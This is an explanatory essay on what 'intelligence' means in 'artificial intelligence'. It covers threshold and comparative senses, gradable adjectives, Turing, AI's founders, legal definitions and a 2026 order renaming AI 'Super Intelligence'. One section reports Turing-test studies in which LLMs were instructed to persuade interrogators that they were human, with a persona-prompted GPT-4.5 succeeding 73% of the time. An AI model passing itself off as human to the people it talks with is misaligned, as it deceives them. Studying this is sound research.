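# What "intelligence" means in "artificial intelligence": the capacity to reason or comparison with the average human

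## Two senses of "intelligence"

The term "artificial intelligence" (AI) refers both to a field of research and to the machines and computer programs it produces. These do work that people ordinarily do by thinking, such as playing chess, planning routes, recognising faces or answering questions. People have never agreed on what "intelligence" requires in this term. Some apply the word to any system that can reason or solve problems to some degree, and others reserve it for systems that match or beat human beings.

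A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text, often with further training to solve problems step by step. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with broad ability across cognitive tasks, and most definitions of it set some human standard. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. AGI and superintelligence therefore involve a comparison with people, but it is less clear that plain "AI" does.

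In 1000-Word Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an introduction for students, the philosopher Thomas Metcalf defines an AI as a machine or program that "thinks or acts like an average human being", or that surpasses one in cognitive abilities. This standard is appealing because everybody has met average human beings and it excludes thermostats. But it also excludes a robot with exactly the abilities of a dog, which could find its way home, learn its name and work out how to open a bin, and a program that reasoned like a four-year-old. A large share of people fall below the average on any given ability, and nobody concludes that they have no intelligence. The average can also change, so if better schooling raised it, a machine that qualified last year could stop qualifying without any change in the machine.

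Metcalf soon loosens the definition. He allows that many "specific" AIs may already exist, such as chess programs, because they perform like humans at one task that normally takes complex thought or planning. He describes an AGI as having a wide variety of capabilities, probably at or above the level of most humans. He also separates "strong" AI, which would really have a mind equal to or greater than a human one, from "weak" AI, which would only appear to. Humans serve here both as the familiar example of what intelligence is and as the standard for how much of it a machine needs, and the word "average" makes sense only in the second role.

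### Non-intelligent and unintelligent

Philosophers of education separated these two ideas long before there were LLMs, because schools care about one of them and can take the other for granted. According to course notes by a lecturer at the University of the West Indies, the philosopher John Kleinig begins his account of intelligence with two overlapping contrasts: intelligent as opposed to non-intelligent, and intelligent as opposed to unintelligent. A stone is non-intelligent, so it can't do something unintelligent, as a person does when they lock their keys in the car.

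The lecturer explains the difference with colours. Roses are red, daffodils are not red but might have been, and sound waves are not the sort of thing that has a colour. English uses "coloured" for the broad category and "red" or "yellow" for the colours within it, so nobody confuses the two levels. For some other properties, one word covers both. Abortion is a moral question in that it has a moral side, but people also call one answer to it the moral one. Humans are rational animals and flatworms are not, though much of what humans do is irrational. "Intelligent" is ambiguous in the same way. The lecturer thinks such ambiguity is rarely more than a nuisance, which seems right for pupils, since nobody doubts that a pupil has a mind. With a machine, it is an open question both whether it can reason and how it compares with the average human, and people can easily mistake an answer to one for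 an answer to the other.

In *Developing Intelligence* (1992), Robin Barrow briefly discusses the contrast between intelligent and non-intelligent beings. He writes that virtually all humans are intelligent in that sense, while some animals at least appear not to be. His subject is the sense that separates intelligent from unintelligent people, which he calls normative because it involves values. People are considered intelligent in this sense for understanding serious and complex matters, not for being able to tie their shoelaces, though Barrow admits that people disagree about which matters qualify. He requires an understanding of six traditions of inquiry: scientific, ethical, aesthetic, mathematical, philosophical and metaphysical. He grants that a culture without science would not judge anyone's intelligence by scientific understanding.

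A dog fails Barrow's requirement completely, and so does a four-year-old, who cannot tell an aesthetic question from a metaphysical one. This is no objection to Barrow, because he was writing about what schools should teach. But it would be a mistake to use his requirement to decide whether dogs, small children or machines have any intelligence at all.

The philosopher Ned Block draws the same distinction in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) when he discusses the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Block points out that "intelligent" here means something like "the possession of thought or reason", rather than what we mean when we call one person more intelligent than another. He then considers a version of the test in which the judge decides whether each respondent is as intelligent as the average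 human. He finds this version circular, because it defines intelligence by a judge's opinions about intelligence. He also finds it futile, because a judge who would have spotted the machine by its machine-like style may now mark it down for that style, however intelligent it is.

In the *threshold sense*, something is intelligent if it has the capacity to any degree, and the opposite is "non-intelligent". In the *comparative sense*, it is intelligent if it does better than some *comparison class*, such as adult humans, dogs or chess programs, and the opposite is "unintelligent". The philosopher Devin Curry treats comparison as central to intelligence, but most writers on animals and machines use the word in both senses, often within a page.

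### How an adjective gets its cut-off

Linguists have a fairly exact account of how one adjective can work in these two ways. Christopher Kennedy, in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, reviews the research on gradable adjectives, the ones that take "more" and "very". On one leading analysis such an adjective relates things to degrees on a scale. "Tall" relates Kim to every height that she reaches. "Kim is six feet tall" names the degree. "Kim is tall" names none, so the context or the adjective itself has to supply one:

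*x is A* is true when A(*x*) ≥ *s*

Here A(*x*) is the degree to which *x* has the property, and *s* is the standard *x* has to reach. The question is where *s* comes from.

Whether someone is tall depends on a comparison class. A child of 1.25 metres is tall for a five-year-old and short for a fourteen-year-old. Kennedy describes a version of this idea by the linguist Ewan Klein, who requires every comparison class to contain something the adjective is true of and something it is false of. If that holds for "intelligent" in the comparative sense, not all humans can be intelligent for humans. Virtually all humans are intelligent in the threshold sense, as Barrow remarked.

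Kennedy explains why *s* cannot simply be the average of the class, where some linguists have set it. The claim that if one person is tall, then somebody a hair shorter is tall too sounds true, which is why the paradox of the heap (the sorites) is so hard to resolve. If "tall" meant "at least of average height", the claim would be easy to reject, because a hair's difference can take someone from just above the average to just below it. Another proposal is that *s* must be significantly above the average, while Kennedy's own is that the thing must "stand out".

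Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman, whose model Kennedy also describes, get a similar result from the way people communicate. Suppose someone says "That nail is long" to a listener who knows roughly how the lengths of household nails vary. If the cut-off made 75% of nails long, the remark would tell the listener very little, and if it made only 1% of them long, the remark would be unlikely to be true. The listener therefore infers that the cut-off is probably somewhat above the mean length, and estimates that the nail itself is longer still.

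The average-human benchmark in Metcalf's definition matches neither sense of "intelligent". In the everyday comparative sense, calling an adult intelligent places her noticeably above other adults, so an average adult does not qualify. A machine that thinks like an average human would therefore fall short of the comparative standard for adults, but it would far exceed the threshold standard. Anyone who wants the benchmark in the definition of AI has to justify it on grounds other than the meaning of "intelligent".

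"Wet" and "bent", by contrast, are what Kennedy calls minimum-standard adjectives. For these, *s* is at the bottom of the scale, and anything above it counts. A shirt with any noticeable amount of water in it is wet, whether or not it is wetter than most shirts. In *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, Kennedy and McNally use this idea to classify gradable expressions by whether their scales are open or closed and whether their standards are absolute or relative to a context. In its threshold sense, "intelligent" also looks like a minimum-standard adjective.

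Kennedy notes that philosophers may object to the strict sense of "bent" because every physical rod has some minimal bend, so the word would rule nothing out. Intelligence may have the same problem. If its scale runs smoothly down through insects and chess programs to the thermostat, nearly everything that responds to an input has some intelligence, and the threshold is useless. The colour comparison suggests a way round this. Perhaps a stone is off the scale of intelligence altogether, rather than at zero, as a sound wave is off the colour chart. *Multidimensional Adjectives*, by Justin D'Ambrosio and Brian Hedden, similarly limits its account of comparison to things that one can compare in the relevant respect without a category mistake. A calculator and a child differ in amount of intelligence if the threshold is like wetness, but in kind if it is like having a colour. In the second case,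 we need to find out what puts a thing on the scale, and the ability to reason is the most popular candidate.

### Testing the word

Linguists use a few simple tests to tell the two kinds of adjective apart. One is to add a phrase beginning with "for a". Visual Thesaurus' *Language Lounge* explains that such a phrase supplies a context, which suits words like "small" and "talkative" but can sound wrong with "awake" or "wet". "Intelligent for a dog" is good English, but "non-intelligent for a dog" is not, because being non-intelligent doesn't depend on a comparison with other dogs.

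Another test uses "slightly", which Kennedy says goes with adjectives that have a minimum on their scale. "Slightly bent" is fine, but "slightly long" is odd unless it means "slightly too long". "Slightly intelligent" sounds about as odd as "slightly long", so on this test too, the everyday adjective is like "tall".

The two senses are best told apart by what follows from a comparison. If one rod is more bent than another, it is bent, but Kim can be taller than Lee without being tall. The adjective "intelligent" works like "tall", because "Ann is more intelligent than Ben, but neither of them is intelligent" is consistent. The noun works like "bent", because "The crow has more intelligence than the clam, but the crow has no intelligence" is a contradiction. The adjective by itself therefore usually has the comparative sense, and the threshold sense survives mainly in phrases such as "has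 intelligence", "intelligent life" and "non-intelligent". That may be one reason why arguments over whether a program "is intelligent" are hard to settle. Each speaker has a comparison class in mind but doesn't name it, and the classes may differ.

These results deserve only limited weight. Galit Weidman Sassoon, in *Tests of scale structure theory in dimensional and multidimensional adjectives*, finds that such tests give clear answers for words like "straight" and "bent", but less clear ones for words like "familiar" that sum up how a thing does in several respects. "Intelligent" is surely such a word. The slides *Multidimensional adjectives* put "Mary is intelligent" beside "Dan is healthy".

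### Several abilities in one word

Kennedy's chapter is mostly about adjectives with a single dimension, such as "tall". "Tall" is vague but "taller" is not, because heights can be measured. He cautions that it is less clear whether the same holds for "clever" and "good". Two people can differ in memory, verbal skill and planning, with neither ahead on all three, so it may be unclear which of them is cleverer.

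An answer needs what D'Ambrosio and Hedden call an aggregation function, a rule that combines the rankings on separate dimensions into one overall ranking. They argue that a context will often allow more than one such rule, which makes the comparative itself vague. In their example, Bill has very healthy muscles and bones but a mediocre heart, and Suzy's muscles and bones are somewhat less healthy than his. In a long row of possible Suzys, each with a slightly healthier heart than the one before, the first is not as healthy as Bill and the last is, but there seems to be no particular Suzy at whom the answer changes. They also disagree with Kennedy's earlier suggestion that "large", said of a city, means either large in population or large in area. They think it can mean a mixture of both.

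The choice of rule for combining scores can reverse a ranking. Sassoon discusses two common rules, a weighted sum and a weighted product. One very low score can reduce a product far more than a sum, which is why a product suits health, where a single deadly disease outweighs any number of sound organs. Suppose that two invented systems take tests of five equally weighted abilities, each scored from 0 to 1. The first system scores 1 on four tests and 0.1 on the fifth, and the second scores 0.7 on every test. The first has the higher sum (4.1 against 3.5), but the second has the higher product (about 0.17 against 0.1). Sassoon also describes a third kind of reading, which counts the respects in which a thing is good enough. With a pass mark of 0.8, the first system passes four tests and the second passes none. With a pass mark of 0.5, the first still passes four, but the second passes all five.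 None of these rules is a mistake. A program that is superb at some things and hopeless at others can therefore be "more intelligent than" a steady all-rounder under one rule and less so under another, even though its abilities are the same.

The order may not even be consistent. Kennedy reports an argument for this by the linguist Timothy Grinsell, who borrows from Kenneth Arrow's work on voting. If Kim counts as healthier than Lee because of her blood pressure, and Lee as healthier than Pat because of his weight, it does not follow that Kim is healthier than Pat, whereas with "taller" it would.

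### Whether, and how much

The table applies both senses to five cases. The threshold it uses is the effective and efficient use of skills under a flexible plan, which is how the UWI lecturer, following a writer named Schwartz, describes intelligent activity. A stricter threshold would change some of the answers.

| Case | Threshold sense: any intelligence at all? | Comparative sense: better than whom? |
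|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No. It runs fixed procedures and has no plan to adjust. | Faster and more accurate at arithmetic than any person; ordinary among calculators. |
| Dog | Yes, if flexible learning and problem-solving are enough. | May be clever for a dog; well below adult humans on most human tests. |
| Four-year-old child | Yes. | May be bright for a four-year-old; below the average adult on nearly every test. |
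| Chess program | Disputed. It adapts its play to the opponent's moves, but only within chess. | Far above the best humans at chess; strong or weak among chess programs; no result on anything else. |
| LLM | Disputed. Much depends on whether what it does counts as reasoning. | Above most adults on many tests and below them on others; the overall rank depends on the weighting. |

How well something performs compared with people does not show whether it has intelligence. A calculator outperforms everyone at arithmetic, which takes people real thought, yet it has no intelligence. A child does worse than nearly every adult but plainly has some.

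Metcalf counts chess programs as "specific" AIs because chess normally takes complex thought. But long division also takes a fair amount of thought, and a calculator does it instantly. If performing well at such a task were enough, the calculator would be an AI too. Anyone who wants to exclude the calculator but include the chess program needs a criterion besides performance, such as how the program arrives at its moves or how far it can adapt.

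The test with the crow and the clam showed that having *more* intelligence entails having *some*, so an LLM that really had more intelligence than the average person would have intelligence. Arguments about AI often go wrong by treating a higher exam score as proof of more intelligence, when it establishes only that the LLM got more answers right. Concluding that the LLM is more intelligent requires assuming that the exam measures intelligence in LLMs as it does in people, and that assumption already includes the point in dispute. It is just as common for somebody to find a silly mistake in a chatbot's answer and conclude that the chatbot has no intelligence at all, though nobody would conclude that about a child or a professor who made a silly mistake.

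The question of how much intelligence something has may have no general answer. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, quoted by the UWI lecturer, compares it to asking "How much Efficiency is there in British Railways?" One can compare this year's punctuality with last year's, or accident rates with those of the Belgian railways, but the results do not add up to a quantity of efficiency. The lecturer thinks Ryle goes a little too far. A quick marathon takes far longer than a slow 1,000 metres, but "quick" means the same for both races: in much less time than is normal for that kind of race. Adding up the raw times would be foolish, but one could first convert them to a common scale. Something similar might be possible for intelligence, and an intelligent person might be someone who tends to do many things intelligently, as a prudent person tends to act prudently.

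Ryle's objection does not rule out asking whether something was done intelligently. A railway can run an efficient service between two towns even though it has no total quantity of efficiency. Similarly, one can ask whether a dog opened a gate intelligently, or whether an LLM found a proof intelligently, without an overall score for either.

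## How AI's founders and its laws define the word

AI's founders mostly asked whether a machine could do particular things intelligently, a kind of question that Ryle's objection doesn't rule out. Nearly all of their definitions refer to people, either as examples of intelligence or as judges of it, but hardly any require a machine to match the average human.

### Turing's observers

In 1948, before the field of AI had a name, the mathematician Alan Turing wrote a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory that *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* describes as AI's first manifesto. He argued that how far we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own "state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. We are little inclined to see intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict, so one person may consider a machine intelligent while another,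 who has found out its rules, does not. For this reason, Turing called the idea of intelligence "emotional" rather than mathematical.

Turing suggested a chess experiment using a "paper machine", a set of written rules that a person works through by hand. A rather poor chess player exchanges moves with an opponent in another room, without knowing whether that opponent is another rather poor player or someone working the paper machine. Turing thought the player might find it quite difficult to tell. Neither opponent has to play well. The result depends heavily on who is guessing, since a strong player might recognise the rules within a few moves.

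This is a convincing account of how people apply the word, but it would be a strange account of what it takes to have intelligence, because a machine could then lose its intelligence when somebody read its instructions. A neurologist who learned to predict everything a patient said would not have shown that the patient couldn't think. Turing wrote about the extent to which "we regard" something as intelligent, which fits the first account, though the word "emotional" suggests he may have meant more.

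Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, replaces chess with conversation. He starts from the question "Can machines think?" but refuses to answer it from the ordinary meanings of the words, since that would amount to taking something like a Gallup poll. His imitation game has three players: a man, a woman, and an interrogator in another room who knows the other two only as X and Y and sends them typed questions. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will misidentify the players as often as before. Later versions usually drop the man and the woman, as in Block's description of the Turing test.

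Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that "an average interrogator" would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. "Average" here describes the judge. The machine only has to answer as some person might, even one who is bad at arithmetic. In Turing's sample answers, the respondent declines to write a sonnet, saying it never could write poetry, then takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gives 105,621, which is 100 too low.

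Turing also did not make success in the game a requirement for thinking. He considers the objection that a machine might think in a way very different from how people do, and calls it very strong. He replies only that the objection need not trouble us if a machine does play the game well. Success is then evidence of intelligence in the threshold sense, but failure does not prove that a machine lacks it, since a robot with the mind of a dog would quickly fail too.

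### A machine wins the game

Turing's fifty years ended in 2000. Two decades later, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen began running large versions of the test. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) describes a public online game that included GPT-4, an LLM from OpenAI. With the best set of instructions (the "prompt"), GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, against 66% for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a controlled version, in which the rates were 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people. Interrogators in both studies talked to one partner at a time. Turing's version is probably harder for a machine, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person.

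In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used the three-player version with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as interrogator. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games with a median length of eight messages.

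The systems were GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the older GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Every LLM had instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were also told to adopt the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang.

| System | Interrogators picked it as the human | Interrogators picked the real human |
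|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed more human to the interrogators than the actual humans did. Turing's forecast was undemanding, since both LLMs met it overall even without the persona and ELIZA missed it by only seven percentage points. Jones and Bergen's standard was stricter. It required that interrogators do no better than chance, and only the two systems with a persona met it in both groups of participants.

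It is less clear that the interrogators were judging intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. To explain their verdicts, they most often cited linguistic style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Some of the most accurate verdicts rested on a player's *not* knowing something that any AI should know. Giving GPT-4.5 a description of a slangy introvert to play doubled its success rate, but it would be odd to conclude that the description doubled its intelligence. The game measures resemblance to a person, which takes only as much intelligence as the questions require. Five minutes of small talk doesn't require much. More searching questions could require a great deal, but Block's objection that no behaviour is enough without the right process behind it would still apply.

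### Tasks that take intelligence when people do them

The field got its name from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), a grant application for a workshop at Dartmouth College. Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* reports that the Oxford English Dictionary gives this as the first use of the term. In the application, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve "problems now reserved for humans". In the full typescript, they also take the problem of AI to be making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human.

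Marvin Minsky, one of the four applicants, gave this idea its best-known form in 1968, when he defined AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. The definition uses people to pick out the tasks, but it doesn't say how well a machine has to do them. A tourist who puzzles out a French menu needs intelligence to do it, even if she gets half the dishes wrong. A program that translates the menu equally badly has therefore done something that would require intelligence in a person, even though most French speakers would do better.

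Minsky's definition works only if "intelligence" has the threshold sense. In the comparative sense, AI would include only tasks that take an unusually clever person. That would include proving theorems but exclude following a bedtime story, even though researchers spent decades trying to get machines to follow simple stories.

The definition has other weaknesses. Like Metcalf's case for counting chess programs as AI, it would count a pocket calculator as AI. It is unclear whether it covers seeing and walking, which people do without apparent thought but engineers found extremely hard to automate. It also describes what the machine does and doesn't imply that the machine *has* intelligence. That would follow only if nothing could do the task without intelligence, which is a much stronger claim than that people can't do it without intelligence.

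Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, came closer to a human benchmark in their 1975 lecture on computer science as an empirical inquiry. They proposed that a system that manipulates symbols has what it needs for "general intelligent action", by which they meant the same scope of intelligence as in human action. Such a system can act in ways that suit its own ends and adapt to its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. This compares the system with people on breadth, so a slow system that handled every kind of situation clumsily might qualify, while a brilliant chess program would not. Most definitions of AGI also include breadth, and add a level of performance.

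John McCarthy, who also signed the Dartmouth application, later moved away from the human example. His *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, last revised in 2007, defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, and says that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. McCarthy denies that "Is this machine intelligent or not?" has a yes-or-no answer and calls some programs "somewhat intelligent", so his is a threshold definition with a low threshold. But he admits that nobody can yet define intelligence without relating it to human intelligence, because nobody can say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent.

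Nils Nilsson's *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010) defines intelligence just as broadly, as the quality that enables an entity to function appropriately and with foresight in its environment. He places people, animals and some machines on one continuum, with "smart" cameras near the bottom. An ordinary thermostat presumably doesn't qualify because it lacks foresight, but one that learns when the family comes home and warms the house beforehand has a little foresight. Nilsson could accept that result, since he already includes cameras, though some readers will see it as a reason to reject the definition.

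### Withdrawing the word

The Dartmouth description refers to "problems now reserved for humans," so a problem stops fitting it once machines solve that problem routinely. Many people then also stop believing that the problem takes intelligence, which is known as the AI effect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter recorded the slogan "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" in 1979 and credited it to the programmer Larry Tesler.

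Chess is the usual example of a task once thought to require intelligence. In 1958 Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavour. Hofstadter speculated in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and prefer to discuss poetry. In 1996 an early version of IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter then said that he used to think chess required thought but now realised it didn't, much as one can fly without flapping one's wings. The next year Deep Blue won a match against Kasparov by examining around 200 million positions a second, without having general intelligence.

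Hofstadter's reasoning is sound, though it can look like bad faith. If only an intelligent thing can play championship chess, and Deep Blue plays it, then Deep Blue is intelligent. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can reject the first premise if they have a reason to. The way Deep Blue worked provided one, because it showed that fast search, combined with a good method of scoring positions, can replace whatever Kasparov does at the board. That was a discovery about chess. It doesn't make Kasparov's play less intelligent, since he can't examine 200 million positions a second and has to think.

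The complaint about brute force also predates Deep Blue's victory. McCarthy and colleagues observed in 1955 that one can solve a well-defined problem by trying every possible answer in order, and they wanted a measure of efficiency that would exclude this method. Deep Blue was more selective than that, but it still relied on examining far more positions than any person could. The imitation game drew early doubts too. Jones and Bergen cite a critic who argued in 1964 that human judges are too fallible for the test to be hard enough.

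The AI effect becomes bad faith when people stop calling a machine intelligent for a reason that would apply to any machine. "It is only following its program" is such a reason, and so is "we know how it works", which may one day be true of the brain. Turing's 1948 remark explains why the second reason is tempting. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky similarly describes "intelligence" as our name for whichever of the mind's problem-solving processes we don't yet understand. If people used the word that way, nobody could explain intelligence, because a process would stop counting as intelligence once we understood it.

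One way to tell whether an objection is honest is to see what people say when it no longer applies. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program, while searching about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Anyone who denied that Deep Blue was intelligent only because it relied on brute-force search should at least reconsider for AlphaZero. They may still object that AlphaZero can do little besides play board games, which is a separate objection about breadth.

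### What the laws count

Lawmakers need a definition so that companies and courts know which software a rule covers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, revised its definition in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 follows it closely. In both, an AI system is a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Whether software counts as AI therefore depends on whether it infers how to generate its outputs. Neither definition mentions human abilities or explains what intelligence is.

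According to the preamble to the AI Act, inference goes beyond basic data processing and makes learning, reasoning or modelling possible. The preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules people wrote. A pocket calculator is therefore not an AI system, but a junk-mail filter that has learned from examples can be one. This is a *process criterion*, a test of how a system arrives at its answers, regardless of their quality.

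In guidelines published in 2025, the European Commission uses the criterion to exclude from the definition a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions by rules of thumb, without learning from data. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, worked broadly this way, so it might not count as AI in Europe, while the junk-mail filter does. This makes sense for a law about the risks of systems that learn, but it is a poor guide to which of the two is more intelligent.

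American federal law uses an older OECD wording. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the main sentence, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". It mentions people only as the ones who set the goals. That sentence alone might cover a thermostat, which decides when to turn on the heating, but a thermostat is a much worse fit for the rest of the definition, which describes systems that perceive their environment, build models from what they perceive and use those models to work out options. An earlier defence law, for the 2019 fiscal year, lists several kinds of AI, including systems that solve tasks requiring "human-like" perception, cognition or planning. This compares AI with the kind of thing humans do, but the law sets no score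 to reach.

### "Super Intelligence" by order

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Donald Trump issued on 29 September, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The requirement covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not statutes. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes a clause under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, so for now the new name covers the same systems as the old one.

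Unlike "artificial", which describes where something comes from, "super" describes how good it is. But the definition behind both names only determines what qualifies and sets no level of performance. Under the order, a junk-mail filter that meets the statutory definition is Super Intelligence, though it is nothing like what researchers mean by "superintelligence".

The order justifies the change by stating that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use. The Dartmouth application makes that hard to accept, because its four signatories envisioned machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence and improve themselves. They badly underestimated the difficulty, since they hoped for a significant advance in a single summer.

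Agencies have adopted the new term unevenly. Giella found both names on the State Department's page about its supply-chain initiative. Giella also found "AI" in half of the 12 Office of Science projects listed in a Department of Energy announcement about "Super Intelligence". California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier LLM that has reached or is close to "the high bar of super intelligence". Like researchers, he reserves the term for a comparison with people.

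The difference could matter in legislation. Dickey reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition of "super intelligence". Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence. A ban that used the order's definition would cover junk-mail filters as well as what researchers mean by the word, systems that far outperform people.

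## Reasoning as a minimum requirement

Few people would call a junk-mail filter intelligent, even if a statute did, and many would say this is because it can't reason. That answer suggests a minimum requirement for intelligence. In this threshold sense, a thing is intelligent if it can reason at all, however slowly or badly. Meeting the requirement doesn't depend on how the thing compares with others. A person who needs an hour for a puzzle that others finish in a minute has still reasoned, and so has someone who gets it wrong.

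Even if bad reasoning counts as reasoning, not every wrong answer comes from reasoning, since a tossed coin also gives wrong answers. Suppose a man sees wet streets and concludes that it rained, when in fact a cleaning lorry wet them. His reasoning is hasty, but it is reasoning, because his conclusion depends on what he believes about streets and rain. If somebody mentions the lorry, he will probably change his mind. A man who blames his neighbours for everything, whatever anyone tells him, is hardly reasoning about them.

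Reasoning, which philosophers also call inference, takes place in somebody's thinking, whereas an argument is a set of statements that can exist without anyone thinking about it. In *What is inference?*, the philosopher Paul Boghossian (2012) gives a simple example. He wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet. From these beliefs he forms a new one, that the streets are wet, and he chooses his shoes accordingly.

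That description fits adults well enough. To apply it to machines, animals and infants, we need to know which part of it is essential, and the possible requirements range from very weak to very strong.

### From thermostats to plovers

The weakest candidate for a minimum requirement is that a thing's outputs depend on its inputs. A thermostat qualifies, because it turns on the heating when the room gets cold. McCarthy, who set a low threshold for intelligence, wrote in 1979 that even machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. The philosopher John Searle replied in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that the mind would then be everywhere, and AI research could no longer explain what distinguishes a mind from a thermostat or a liver. He pointed out that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. This list is a little too strict, since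 a dog's belief that it is time for a walk is hardly dogmatic, but his main objection is right. If dependence on inputs were enough, everything would be intelligent, including a stone, which gets warmer in the sun.

A more demanding candidate is the flexible use of information towards a goal. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, discusses two examples from the philosopher Hilary Kornblith. A frog that flicks its tongue at flies will also suck up a lead pellet rolled past it, then a second and a third. When a possible predator comes near a piping plover's nest, the plover pretends to have a broken wing, lures the animal away and then flies off, but it stops doing this for a particular animal once it has learned that the animal is harmless. Kornblith concludes that the plover reasons, because it combines what it sees with what it remembers, and the content of both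 affects what it does.

Infants also pass this test. In experiments by the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier, babies two or three months old learned to kick to move a mobile tied to one ankle with a ribbon. A thermostat and a pocket calculator fail because each responds to a given input in one fixed way.

The test is still too broad. The human immune system stores information about germs, responds faster when they return and adapts to new ones, which helps keep the body alive. But nobody thinks white blood cells reason. Boghossian gives another kind of counterexample, a gloomy man who can't think "I am having so much fun" without then thinking of all the suffering in the world. The content of the first thought causes the second, but he has not inferred the second from the first. This case is a stronger objection to Kornblith's formula than to the flexibility test, because the man's habit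 is rigid and serves no goal. Still, it shows that one thought can lead to another because of what both are about, without any reasoning.

### Conclusions from premises

The gloomy man's second thought doesn't follow from his first. A third candidate therefore requires a system to combine contents so that a conclusion follows from premises. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum develop a version of this in *Inferential transitions*, where the core of inference is a step between language-like mental representations, guided by rules built into the system. One such rule might lead from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q", whatever P and Q happen to be. The gloomy man has only a link between two particular thoughts, which would not help him with any others.

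An automated theorem prover derives conclusions from premises by rules of logic, and many of these programs use a method called resolution. For example, to prove that the streets are wet, the program stores the premises "it rained" and "either it did not rain or the streets are wet". It then adds the opposite of the conclusion, "the streets are not wet". This statement and the second premise together imply "it did not rain", which contradicts the first premise. The three statements therefore can't all be true, so if the premises are true, the streets are wet.

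The theorem prover meets the third requirement better than most people do, since every step it takes is valid. (The requirement can't include validity, because the man who misjudged the wet streets was still reasoning.) Even the calculator may qualify, because 56 follows from 7 × 8 by the rules of arithmetic. But either machine can meet the requirement only if its symbols have contents. Users take the symbols to stand for rain, streets or numbers, but the theorem prover would run in exactly the same way if they stood for something else or for nothing.

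Dogs and infants surely have thoughts about things such as food or a parent, but it is hard to tell whether they ever combine those thoughts by a general rule.

### Abstract concepts

The philosopher Edward Feser sets a higher standard in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. He is replying to a *Nature* article by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who define general intelligence by the breadth and depth of a system's abilities in areas like mathematics, language and science. Feser objects that these abilities are effects of intelligence, not intelligence itself. Water is clear and liquid at room temperature, but its chemical composition is what makes it water, and heavy water looks the same. He adds that a definition based on abilities can't distinguish real intelligence from a good imitation, just as defining gold as a yellow metal can't distinguish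 it from pyrite.

Feser holds that intelligence essentially consists of three connected capacities: forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions, and inferring further propositions from these by logic. An abstract concept covers every case of its kind. Any drawn or imagined triangle has sides of particular lengths, but the concept of a triangle applies to all triangles. This is the traditional view of Aristotle's followers. It requires no particular level of performance, so somebody who forms simple propositions and reasons slowly from them has intelligence.

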